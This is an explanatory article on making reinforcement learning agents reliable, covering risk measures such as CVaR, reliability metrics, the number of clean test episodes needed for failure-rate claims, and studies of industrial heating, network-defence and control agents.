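# Reliable reinforcement learning: interpretable policies, risk-aware objectives, transfer and temporal abstraction

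## Why can a reinforcement learning system with a good average score be unreliable?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in its environment. The agent receives a numerical reward for the results of its actions, rather than examples of the right action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. Agents trained this way have beaten world champions at Go and the video game Dota 2, and have controlled stratospheric balloons and the plasma in tokamaks, a type of experimental fusion reactor.

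Researchers usually judge a reinforcement learning agent by its average score over many attempts. Reliability is a stricter standard, which requires the agent to meet its requirements consistently and without unacceptable failures under the conditions of use. A high average does not guarantee this, because it can hide rare disasters and may have been measured under conditions unlike those in which the agent will be used.

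### The decision problem

The standard way to state a reinforcement learning problem is as a Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's best-known textbook, illustrates the MDP with a recycling robot. A robot that carries goods from warehouse shelves to a packing station works equally well as an example.

An MDP has five parts. The states are the situations the robot can be in. This example has two, battery charged and battery low, though a real robot's state would include its position, its load and the people nearby. The actions are to fetch an item or to recharge. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. A trip on a charged battery always delivers the item, and leaves the battery charged with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2. Recharging always leaves the battery charged. A trip on a low battery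 delivers the item with probability 0.9 and leaves the battery low. With probability 0.1 the robot breaks down on the trip, and someone has to carry it to the charger, where it starts again fully charged. The reward for each step is 1 for a delivered item, 0 for recharging and −10 for a breakdown. The discount factor, γ, is 0.9 here, so a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action contain everything from the past that helps predict the next state. The assumption fails if the robot's wheels wear down and no sensor measures the wear.

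A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, here one shift, and running a fixed policy for an episode is a rollout. The return is the total reward of the episode after discounting:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Chance affects the transitions, so the same policy earns different returns on different shifts. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward, meaning the average over all the ways the shift might go. The Bellman equation links the value of a state to the value of the state that comes next, s′:

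V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

If the robot follows the policy "fetch when charged, recharge when low", and the shift is long enough that its end hardly matters, the equation gives V(charged) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.8 V(charged) + 0.2 V(low)] and V(low) = 0.9 V(charged). The solution is V(charged) ≈ 8.47 and V(low) ≈ 7.63. Making one risky trip on a low battery and then returning to the policy would be worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 7.63) + 0.1 × (−10 + 0.9 × 8.47), or about 6.84. That is less than 7.63, so the robot should recharge.

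A learning algorithm usually starts without the transition probabilities and has to learn from experience, but it still seeks the policy with the highest expected return. Which policy that is depends heavily on the rewards. If the penalty for a breakdown were 2 instead of 10, the risky trip would be worth slightly more than recharging, and a robot following the optimal policy would break down on one in ten of its low-battery trips.

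### What the average leaves out

Suppose training produces two policies for the robot. Policy A takes the long way round the loading bay and earns a return of 10 in every episode. Policy B cuts through the bay. It earns 12 in 98 episodes out of 100, and in the other two it hits a forklift and earns −88. B's average is (98 × 12 − 2 × 88) / 100 = 10, the same as A's, so the two policies are equally good under the standard objective. If B earned 12.1 in each episode without a collision, it would rank above A.

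An objective that depends only on the average return is risk-neutral. A risk-averse objective gives bad outcomes more weight than the average does. Two measures that came from finance are common in this work. Value at risk (VaR) is the return at a chosen low percentile, for example the 5th. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR(u) du

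Financial texts often apply both measures to losses, but here we apply them to returns, so higher is better. For α = 5%, CVaR is the average return of the worst five episodes in a hundred. A's worst five all return 10, so its CVaR is 10. B's worst five are the two collisions and three ordinary shifts, so its CVaR is (2 × −88 + 3 × 12) / 5 = −28.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 10 | 10 |
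| 5% VaR | 10 | 12 |
| 5% CVaR | 10 | −28 |

VaR ranks B above A. B collides in only 2% of episodes, so its return at the 5th percentile is 12, however bad the collisions are. CVaR includes the collisions, but its value depends on α. For B, it is −88 at α = 2%, −8 at 10%, and 10 at 100%, where it equals the ordinary average. Other risk measures can rank the same policies differently.

A designer who knows in advance how bad a collision is can correct the reward and keep the average as the objective. If a collision is worse than −88, the designer should give it a lower number. At −200, B's average falls to 7.76 and A has the higher average. In practice, though, the right number is often unknown. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs the heating network of a research factory.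 Gas and electricity have market prices, but a secure supply of heat and low wear on the machines do not, so the engineers had to choose weights for them, using the existing rule-based controller as a reference.

Agents in experiments can also earn high reward while behaving unacceptably. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), a standard agent on a simulated navigation task with a safety limit of 10 on cost earned high reward but severely violated the limit in deployment. Two other agents, which adapted to the conditions they met, had much lower costs but still exceeded the limit.

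### Training is not deployment

An average score is measured over some set of conditions, which in a typical project are those of a simulator. A training run, one complete execution of the learning algorithm from one random seed, produces a policy that engineers then freeze and put to work. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix", in which the deployed agent learns nothing until its performance drops and someone retrains it. They define deployment as putting a trained policy into its intended environment, where it makes real decisions.

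The factory heating network shows how much can change in that step. Its MDP is similar to the warehouse robot's but larger. The state includes three temperatures for each heat store, the demand for heat and the price of electricity. Every 180 seconds, the agent sets two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store to one of three levels each, which gives 81 possible actions. Lademann and colleagues calibrated their simulator on data from the real plant, but its totals over a two-day check were still off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. In the real factory, the agent ran stably but performed significantly worse than in simulation. As a safeguard, a rule-based controller takes over whenever the temperature in the buffer store leaves its permitted range.

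Even an agent trained in a perfect simulator could become unreliable, because the world keeps changing after deployment. Behdin and colleagues distinguish four kinds of change. The agent's own actions can alter its environment: when the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, the driver moves, so the next assignment starts with drivers in different places. The environment can also change by itself, as seasons pass or hardware ages. The goals can change when regulations or priorities do. Finally, the agent can meet situations that were absent from training, including rare ones with severe consequences that it has in effect learned to treat as impossible.

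They propose letting the agent keep learning in use wherever a reward signal is still available, and they cite commercial results. Lyft credited its continually learning system with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. The coding tool Cursor reported that a frequently retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These are gains in average performance, though, and are little evidence about rare failures. Continual learning also makes the system harder to vouch for, since the policy in use tomorrow may not be the one engineers tested today. Lyft's engineers wrote that it is difficult to trust an algorithm that can update itself, and they ran extensive experiments before the global rollout.

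### The nine challenges of 2019

Much of the current discussion goes back to a short workshop paper, *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In it, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester asked why agents that did so well in simulation were used so little elsewhere, and listed nine obstacles. The table restates these obstacles for the warehouse robot and relates them to four possible requirements for reliability: people understand the policy, rare bad outcomes count, behaviour holds up when conditions change, and long tasks have a manageable structure.

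| Challenge | In the warehouse | Requirement it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from fixed logs | The only data come from the old controller's shifts | Surviving change |
| Learning from few samples on the real system | Every practice shift costs money | None directly |
| Large, continuous state and action spaces | Position, speed and load all vary smoothly | None directly |
| Safety constraints | The robot must keep clear of people | Rare bad outcomes |
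| Hidden or changing conditions | No sensor measures the wear on the wheels | Surviving change |
| Unclear, multiple or risk-sensitive goals | Speed competes with energy use and breakages | Rare bad outcomes |
| Explainable policies | A supervisor wants to know why the robot stopped | Understanding |
| Decisions in real time | Braking cannot wait for a long calculation | None directly |
| Delays in sensors, actuators or rewards | A packing error comes to light days later | Long tasks, in part |

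Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote that an algorithm in a factory "needs to work on every robot, not just on average". They recommended reporting the average return together with CVaR, the number of violations of each safety constraint, and the worst case over a range of altered environments.

The 2019 paper proposed tests but ran none. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built eight of the nine challenges into simulated control tasks and trained two of the strongest algorithms of the time on them. They left out the ninth, explainability, because they had no objective way to score it. Mild versions of the challenges did little harm individually. The researchers then combined several: short delays, some noise, sensors that occasionally stuck or dropped out, slightly altered physics and a few irrelevant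 inputs. One algorithm's average score fell from 983 to 514 on a walking task and from 934 to 103 on a harder humanoid task. At the hardest setting, its scores were 60 and about 1.

These agents had trained under the difficult conditions, so unfamiliarity does not explain the losses. In a separate test, the researchers trained policies in the normal environment and then changed physical properties such as limb length or ground friction. In many cases the policy failed completely.

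In the same study, the researchers also tried to make the average score reflect safety. They mixed the task reward with a reward for respecting safety constraints and varied the balance. Violations fell quickly as the safety share rose, but too large a share ruined performance on the task. A designer can therefore make a system safer through the reward, but has to find the right balance by experiment for each task.

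The algorithms in these experiments are now old, and neither was designed to handle such difficulties, so their scores don't show what is possible today. But benchmarks still differ from practice. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) found that they tend to present idealised environments that are fully observable and do not change. On the paper's more realistic tasks, standard algorithms were competitive with rule-based controllers, which suggests that the obstacles are serious but not insurmountable.

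### Four requirements, as a proposal

Each of the four requirements answers a particular kind of failure.

One kind of unreliability is that nobody can predict what the policy will do. A neural network may steer the warehouse robot well for months while its owners have no idea how it will react to a blocked aisle. They might instead use an interpretable policy, one whose form a person can read and follow, such as a small decision tree. Or they might keep the network and rely on a post-hoc explanation, an account of the policy produced after training. People may need to understand a policy even when it performs well. Lademann and colleagues warn that an agent can run a plant well and still lose the operators' acceptance because its pattern of operation looks so different from the one they know.

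Policy B shows the second failure, in which a rare disaster has little effect on the average. To address it, training, testing or both must give such outcomes extra weight.

The third failure occurs when conditions change. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use, and a reliable agent must still behave well under it. A related aim is transfer, which means applying what an agent learned in some tasks or environments to others, so that it does not have to learn from scratch in a new warehouse.

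Finally, a task can be too long to learn or check one step at a time. An agent that decides every 180 seconds makes 3,360 decisions in a week, and a person reviewing them one by one would learn very little about the plan behind them. Temporal abstraction means choosing and reasoning over courses of action that last many steps, such as "restock aisle four", which are usually formalised as options. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of this research, explains that an agent using longer actions needs fewer predictions to plan equally far ahead, so fewer errors accumulate. It adds that only some of these methods produce behaviour that people find easier to follow.

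Temporal abstraction has the weakest case of the four requirements. It does not appear among the nine challenges of 2019, and the 2020 follow-up mentions options only as a possible route to explainability. It may be better to think of temporal abstraction as a means to reliability rather than a requirement for it. A robot that chose every wheel movement separately could still be reliable if someone managed to train and check it.

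These four criteria are not set by a standards body or agreed on by researchers, and other lists differ. Jain, in *Towards Reliable Reinforcement Learning Systems*, asks that agents behave safely and consistently and learn efficiently from limited data. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, names two central difficulties, the shortage of data from exploration and changes in the deployment environment, and adds replicability and valid statistical inference to the goals. The four criteria omit learning from limited data, although a system that needs a million practice shifts may never be deployed in a real warehouse. It is also unclear whether meeting all four is enough, or whether a system needs to meet every one. That depends on whether systems built to meet them fail less often in use.

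## How is reliability measured, and how much testing does a claim of reliability need?

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply this definition to AI. They argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use (the "operational envelope") and documented evidence. "The warehouse robot is reliable" includes none of these. A testable claim would be "In this building, with up to twenty people on the floor, the robot hits a person or a vehicle less than once in 10,000 eight-hour shifts."

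The evidence also has to include exposure, meaning how much the system was used while its failures were being counted. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars on public roads in California. Between December 2017 and November 2019, four companies recorded 479 disengagements, or occasions when a car left autonomous mode. Waymo had the most, 224, and Pony AI the fewest, 43. But Waymo's cars drove much further, so its rate was lower, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles against Pony AI's 0.225. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. A disengagement is not a crash, and the count leaves out dangerous driving when nobody takes over.

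Research on reinforcement learning rarely reports failure rates of this kind. Its measures of reliability mostly describe how much an agent's score varies.

### Seven measures of variability

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed a set of measures that researchers still use. Scores can vary over time within a training run, between training runs, and between rollouts of a finished policy. For each kind of variation, the paper measures both dispersion and risk. Dispersion is the width of the distribution, measured by the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Risk is the severity of the distribution's bad tail, measured by CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes.

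| Where scores vary | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time, within one training run | IQR of the changes from one evaluation to the next | Short-term: CVaR of those changes. Long-term: CVaR of the drawdown |
| Between training runs | IQR across runs at the same stage of training | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Between rollouts of a fixed policy | IQR of the returns | CVaR of the returns |

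Suppose an agent's scores at six evaluations during training are 0, 40, 70, 30, 80 and 75. The changes between them are +40, +30, −40, +50 and −5. The dispersion measure uses these changes because the raw scores also spread out when an agent improves. In ascending order, the changes are −40, −5, 30, 40 and 50, with quartiles at −5 and 40, so the IQR is 45. Chan and colleagues calculate the IQR in a sliding window, but this curve is short enough to be a single window. An agent that improved by 15 points every time would have an IQR of 0.

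Short-term risk is the average of the worst changes. With α at 20%, that means the worst one of the five, which is −40.

Long-term risk depends on the drawdown, the current score minus the highest score so far. On this curve the drawdowns are 0, 0, 0, −40, 0 and −5, and the worst third, −40 and −5, average −22.5. Here a single sudden drop accounts for both short-term and long-term risk, but the two can differ. If the agent had slid from 70 to 30 in four steps of 10, its worst single change would be −10, but its largest drawdown would still be −40.

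Algorithms with higher scores also tend to have larger swings, so Chan and colleagues divide these results by the range of performance, defined as the 95th-percentile score minus the starting score. For this curve the range is 78.75, and the agent at one point lost about half of what it had gained. In a simulator, such a drop mainly means that engineers must save and test the policy more often to catch it at its best, but a real plant would run badly for a while.

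The measures across runs use many training curves. If five training runs finish with scores of 82, 80, 78, 75 and 20, the IQR is only 5, because it excludes the extremes. CVaR at 20% is 20, the score of the failed run.

The same thing happens with a fixed policy. Policy B, under which the warehouse robot collides in 2% of episodes, has an IQR of 0, as good as the cautious Policy A's. Only CVaR reveals the collisions, and only if the test includes one. In 30 rollouts, the chance that B never collides is 0.98³⁰, or 55%, and in that case B appears to always earn 12 and looks strictly better than A.

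### The best scores and the most consistent scores

Chan and colleagues applied their measures in two experiments. In the first, they trained five algorithms (REINFORCE, DDPG, PPO, TD3 and SAC) on simulated control tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk. They ran each algorithm 30 times per task and tested each final policy in 30 rollouts. SAC and TD3 had the highest median performance, at about the same level. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training, but after training both ranked relatively poorly on dispersion and risk.

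The second experiment used existing data from four variants of DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, on 60 Atari games with five runs per game. One variant, Rainbow, had significantly better median performance than another, IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, in some cases by a statistically significant margin.

So a designer who picks an algorithm by its typical score may end up with a less consistent one. These experiments don't show how much consistency the designer would lose, because Chan and colleagues turned the results into rankings before combining them across tasks. The rankings also varied by task. SAC was usually at least as consistent across runs as TD3, but it was slightly less consistent on the HalfCheetah task.

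The algorithms all date from 2018 or earlier, so the rankings are now mainly of historical interest. The measures are still more useful, but they are calculated from the reward, so they can't show whether the reward itself is wrong. They also describe variation only under the conditions of the experiment, usually the simulator in which the agent trained, so a policy could score perfectly on all seven and fail in a new building. Variability falls mostly under consistency, one of six dimensions of reliability that Pan and colleagues later listed, drawing in part on a Princeton study of language-model agents. The others are robustness to changed inputs, predictability, safety, recoverability and governability.

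### Why a few training runs mislead

The random seed of a training run determines the network's initial weights and the agent's early experiences, and small differences in these can grow into large differences in the final policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms.

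A few training runs can miss failures that happen fairly often. If one run in ten produces a bad policy, there is a 59% chance that five runs will produce none, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues criticised comparing single scores from a few runs and urged researchers to report intervals that express the uncertainty.

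Reporting only the best run makes the problem worse. If half of all runs succeed, the best of five will succeed 97% of the time, and the published result will not show that the other half fail.

How much variation between training runs matters depends on what the owner plans to deploy. A company that trains twenty policies, tests them thoroughly and installs one can tolerate many failed runs. Those runs use computing time, but only the chosen policy's behaviour matters. A company that retrains its agent every week can tolerate fewer, since each new version comes from a new run that may turn out worse than the last.

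### Rewards and risk in network defence

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used three of Chan and colleagues' measures to study how the reward affects reliability. Their agents defend simulated computer networks against an attacker that tries to take over one machine after another. Designers of such simulators usually write dense rewards, which give feedback at almost every step and combine many penalties. Bates and colleagues compared these with sparse rewards, which are zero except in a few situations.

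The comparison needed a measure that didn't depend on any of the rewards, so the researchers counted the compromised machines at each step, including any that the attacker took and the defender restored within the same step. The usual reward misses those because the simulator calculates it only after the step ends.

The researchers trained 25 agents for each reward and setting, and tested each final policy in 1,000 episodes. For agents trained with the PPO algorithm, the table gives the average number of compromised machines per step and the same figure for the worst 5% of results. Lower numbers are better. Yawning Titan is a simple simulator, used here with chains of 2 to 50 machines. MiniCAGE models a company network with 13 machines in three zones. The rules are for Yawning Titan, and MiniCAGE uses its own versions.

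| Reward at each step | Yawning Titan, average | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| −1 if all are compromised | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | 6.60 | not tested | not tested |
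| Standard dense reward, with costs for actions | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the two sparse rewards given for a clean network clearly did best, both on average and in the tail. The sparse reward that only penalizes total defeat did worst, because an improving defender is totally defeated less and less often and so has little left to learn from. Training with it was still among the smoothest of the five, which shows that a learning curve can be very stable because the agent has stopped learning.

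Bates and colleagues' results for MiniCAGE don't fully support their conclusion that well-chosen sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies. The same two rewards had the best averages by a small margin, but their worst 5% was about 50% worse than with the standard dense reward. Training runs also varied more, at 0.46 and 0.47 on the researchers' normalised measure, against 0.31 for the dense reward. Agents trained on the first reward in the table let the attacker gain far fewer high-level privileges on important machines, but the attacker disrupted the operational server, its final target, 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the dense reward. Which agent is more reliable depends on whether the owner defines failure as a compromised machine or a disrupted server.

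They also tested the effect of changing the order of moves. In the standard setup the attacker always moves first in each step, and in the 50-machine network all 25 agents trained on the second reward learned the best possible defence. When the order was random, which is more realistic, agents trained and tested that way left an average of 18.04 machines compromised. The best of the 25 left only 0.94, so reporting that agent alone would have made the problem look solved.

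The researchers don't claim that sparse rewards are always better. A network starts each episode in the desired state, so the agent receives reward from the beginning, whereas a robot that must first learn to find the right shelf might go a long time without receiving any.

### Learned and conventional controllers

A reliable agent is of little use if an ordinary controller would do the job better. *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) compared four learned controllers (DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2) with a linear-quadratic-integral (LQI) controller, a standard design that engineers compute from a mathematical model of the system. All five had the same objective, a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort.

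The four systems were a chemical reactor, two masses joined by a spring, the steering of an underwater vehicle and the altitude of a small quadrotor. The table compares the gain margin and the squared error summed over the test. The gain margin, measured in decibels, is how much the system's response to a command could grow before the control loop becomes unstable. A larger margin leaves more room for error in the model.

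| System | Squared error, LQI | Squared error, learned | Gain margin, LQI | Gain margin, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor (simulated) | 2.00 | 1.00 to 1.20 | 40.00 | 1.83 to 2.51 |
| Masses and spring (simulated) | 6.04 | 7.13 to 8.56 | 21.15 | 1.43 to 2.85 |
| Underwater vehicle (simulated) | 15.2 | 1.7 to 7.4 | 25.30 | 13.32 to 16.45 |
| Quadrotor (real flight) | 1.60 | 1.80 to 2.30 | not reported | not reported |

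Neither LQI nor the learned controllers were consistently more accurate, but LQI had much larger stability margins. In the spring system, LQI's response could grow about elevenfold before the loop became unstable. With the learned controllers, an increase of 18% to 39% would have made the loop unstable.

A stress test on the underwater vehicle then gave the opposite result. The researchers asked for a larger turn, limited how far and how fast the rudder could move, and added a disturbance, sensor noise and dynamics missing from the controllers' model. The LQI controller went into growing oscillations. All four learned controllers remained stable, although they had not been trained for these conditions. However, they overshot the target by 20% to 58% and took 18 to 25 seconds to settle.

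The gain margin didn't predict this failure because it describes the system near normal operation, where the rudder never reaches its limit. LQI failed through windup, in which a controller keeps accumulating error while its actuator is at its limit, and then overreacts. Windup is well known to engineers and has standard remedies. Agyei and colleagues also used the same LQI settings for every system but adapted the learned controllers' settings to each task. They caution that the result doesn't show that learned controllers are better than controllers designed specifically for robustness. They also conclude that the learned controllers were not significantly better than simple feedback control in standard tasks.

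The main simulation results come from the best saved policy among five training runs. The researchers defend this choice by pointing to low variation between seeds on the underwater vehicle, but TD-MPC2's settling time varied widely, averaging 1.63 seconds with a standard deviation of 2.41. Training also produced too much unstable behaviour to be done on a real vehicle, though it is acceptable in a simulator. On average, DDPG and TD3 produced about 105 unstable episodes per training run, PPO about 1,100 and TD-MPC2 almost 4,000.

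All five controllers completed a sequence of climbs and descents on the real quadrotor. This shows that policies trained in simulation can work on hardware, but it provides little evidence of how often they would fail.

### How many clean episodes are enough?

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its episodes, and the episodes are independent. The probability that it completes n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

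(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes with no failures to support a claim of a failure rate below one in 10,000 episodes.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean episodes needed | Time for 100 robots at one shift a day |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
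| Under 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1 month |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 10 months |
| Under 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 82 years |

By this standard, the tests above are small. Zero failures in 30 rollouts, the number Chan and colleagues used for each policy, is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. Zero failures in 1,000 episodes, the number Bates and colleagues used per agent, would lower that bound to 0.3%. Their 25 agents ran 25,000 episodes in total, but that total can't support a claim about one agent, since each has a different policy. If a quadrotor controller flew its sequence only once, its success is compatible with any failure rate up to 95%.

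The 95% means that a system whose true failure rate is at or above the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular system's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

A good system can also fail the test. A system that fails once in 100,000 episodes has a tenth of the claimed failure rate, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 episodes. Testers can plan for this by allowing one failure and running more episodes. With one failure, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs about 47,000 episodes.

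At a rate of one collision per 10,000 shifts, a fleet of 100 robots working one shift a day would still have three or four collisions a year, because it completes 36,500 shifts. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the collisions are, which the bound does not measure, since a dented shelf and an injured worker each count as one failure.

### What goes wrong with the calculation in use

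The formula assumes that each episode is an independent sample of the conditions of use, that the policy stays the same, and that testers notice every failure. Deployment tends to violate all three assumptions.

Independence is often the first assumption to fail. Suppose the 30,000 simulated shifts take place in 300 warehouse layouts, 100 shifts in each, and the robot fails only when a layout contains a certain kind of corner. Repeating a layout then adds no information, so the test has only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% of layouts instead of 0.01% of shifts. Robots in a fleet usually share one policy, so the same kind of corner would make all of them fail.

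Pan and colleagues found signs in the California data that disengagements are not independent of one another. Waymo's disengagements per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Once Pan and colleagues allowed for this extra variation, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's trend from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still improved, by about 7% and 14% a month respectively.

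Conditions of use also change. If a warehouse is twice as busy before Christmas as it was in the spring, a spring without failures is weak evidence of reliability in those weeks, because few of the test shifts resembled them. Simulator testing has this problem from the start. Running 30,000 simulated episodes is easy, but the resulting bound applies to the simulator, and the real system may behave differently, as it did with the factory heating agent.

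An updated policy also needs a new reliability record. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every retraining as a repair, with a new version number and new tests of whatever the retraining may have affected. Under continual learning, an agent that changes every week has only a week to collect its 30,000 episodes, which is feasible for a company with a very large number of users but not for a single factory.

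Selecting a policy by its test record has a similar effect to updating it. If a company tests ten policies for 30,000 episodes each, and each has a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one will have a perfect record. If the company picks a policy with a perfect record and quotes that record, the 95% confidence no longer holds, and the policy needs a new test.

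Missed failures are easier to correct for if we know how common they are. If monitoring catches 80% of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, and the claim needs 37,500 episodes. A type of failure that monitoring never catches is more worrying, because no number of clean episodes would reveal it. One example is the brief compromises that standard rewards missed in the network simulators.

Testers can reduce the amount of testing needed by concentrating on difficult conditions. Pan and colleagues call this accelerated testing, a method with a long history in engineering. For AI systems, these conditions can include corrupted inputs, tool faults or bad weather. Suppose the robot can fail only when an aisle is blocked, which happens on 1% of shifts. Then 300 blocked-aisle episodes without a failure limit the failure rate to 1% of those shifts, or 1 in 10,000 overall, with a hundredth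 of the testing. This calculation assumes, without checking, that the robot never fails in a clear aisle and that blocked aisles really are that rare.

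## Which measure of risk should an agent optimise?

A risk measure turns the distribution of returns into one number, so an agent can rank policies by something other than their average return. The warehouse robot's two policies both average 10. Policy A always earns 10, while Policy B usually earns 12 but gets −88 in the 2% of episodes in which it collides.

### Five measures compared

A simple way to take account of risk is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average:

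score = E[G] − λ Var(G)

B's returns are either 2 above the average or 98 below it, so the variance is 0.98 × 2² + 0.02 × 98² = 196 and the standard deviation is 14. With λ = 0.1, B scores 10 − 0.1 × 196 = −9.6, and A scores 10.

Penalising variance also penalises unusually high returns. Suppose Policy C usually earns 8, but in 2% of episodes it earns 108. It has the same average and variance as B, so it gets the same score, although it never earns less than 8. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) explains that process engineers still prefer this measure because it matches their notion of process variability. That makes sense for a quantity that can be too high or too low, such as the temperature of a heat store, but a return can't be too high.

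The entropic measure, also known as exponential utility, penalises losses more steeply the larger they are:

score = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)]

The exponential turns a bad return into a very large number, and the logarithm converts the average back into units of return. For B at β = 0.1, collisions contribute 0.02 × e^8.8 ≈ 132.7 to the average and ordinary episodes only 0.3, so the score is −10 × ln 133, or about −49. The risk parameter β matters a great deal, since B scores 8.6 at β = 0.01 and −84 at β = 1. For small β the measure is close to a variance penalty with λ = β/2, and for large β it approaches the worst-case return.

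VaR and CVaR depend only on the bad end of the distribution. The 5% VaR leaves out B's collisions, so an agent that maximised it would have no reason to avoid a disaster that happens in fewer than 5% of episodes. Such an agent would accept more disasters, up to that limit, for a tiny gain in its ordinary return. The 5% CVaR includes the collisions but does not rise when the better 95% of episodes improve.

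The worst case is the lowest possible return, however unlikely, which is −88 for B. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) says it is reasonable to call this the most risk-averse measure. In a real warehouse, the roof could collapse under any policy, so all policies might have the same worst case, and the measure could not rank them.

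| Measure | A | B | C | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10 | How much returns vary |
| Average − 0.1 × variance | 10 | −9.6 | −9.6 | Whether surprises are good or bad |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 10 | −49 | 8.2 | Nothing completely, but good surprises count for little |
| 5% VaR | 10 | 12 | 8 | How bad the worst outcomes are |
| 5% CVaR | 10 | −28 | 8 | Everything above the worst 5% |
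| Worst case | 10 | −88 | 8 | How likely each outcome is |

### Coherence

One way to choose between measures is to ask which general rules they obey. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, set out the four axioms of a coherent risk measure, which come from a 1999 paper in mathematical finance. They state them for costs. For returns, the axioms are:

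- Monotonicity: a policy that never earns less than another must not score lower.
- Translation: adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every return doubles the score.
- Concavity: a blend of two uncertain returns scores at least as high as the same blend of their scores. Together with homogeneity, this means that the score of a total is never lower than the sum of the separate scores.

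| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation | Homogeneity | Concavity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Variance penalty | no | yes | no | yes |
| Entropic | yes | yes | no | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The variance penalty fails in the most damaging way. If C earned 2 more in every episode, it would earn 10 or 110, never less than A. Its score would be 12 − 19.6 = −7.6, so an agent using this penalty would still choose A and give up the chance of an extra 100.

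VaR is not concave, although *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* lists it among the coherent measures. Suppose three robots follow Policy B independently. Each has a 5% VaR of 12, for a sum of 36. But the chance that at least one of them collides is 5.9%, so the 5% VaR of their total return is −64. A manager who checked each robot separately would therefore miss the fleet's large risk. With CVaR, the separate scores add up to −84 and the fleet scores about −66, so checking the robots separately gives a more cautious estimate.

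Doubling all of B's returns lowers its entropic score from −49 to −137, more than twice as far below zero. A company that switched from counting deliveries to counting euros would therefore have to rescale β to keep the same preferences. This dependence on scale is inconvenient but not irrational, since a loss twice as large can be more than twice as bad. Coherence is a useful check, but a measure that fails it can still be a reasonable objective.

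Coherent measures are also sensitive to contaminated data. Shapiro and Li show that a tiny contamination can change their values by any amount but barely changes VaR. If one record in 10,000 of Policy A's returns were −1,000,000, its 5% CVaR would fall from 10 to −1,990, and its 5% VaR would stay at 10. Shapiro and Li suggest measures such as VaR where this robustness matters, but they acknowledge that others see the sensitivity as an advantage because it accounts for large losses. For a safety objective, it seems better to check whether the record is a sensor error than to use a measure that would also miss a real disaster.

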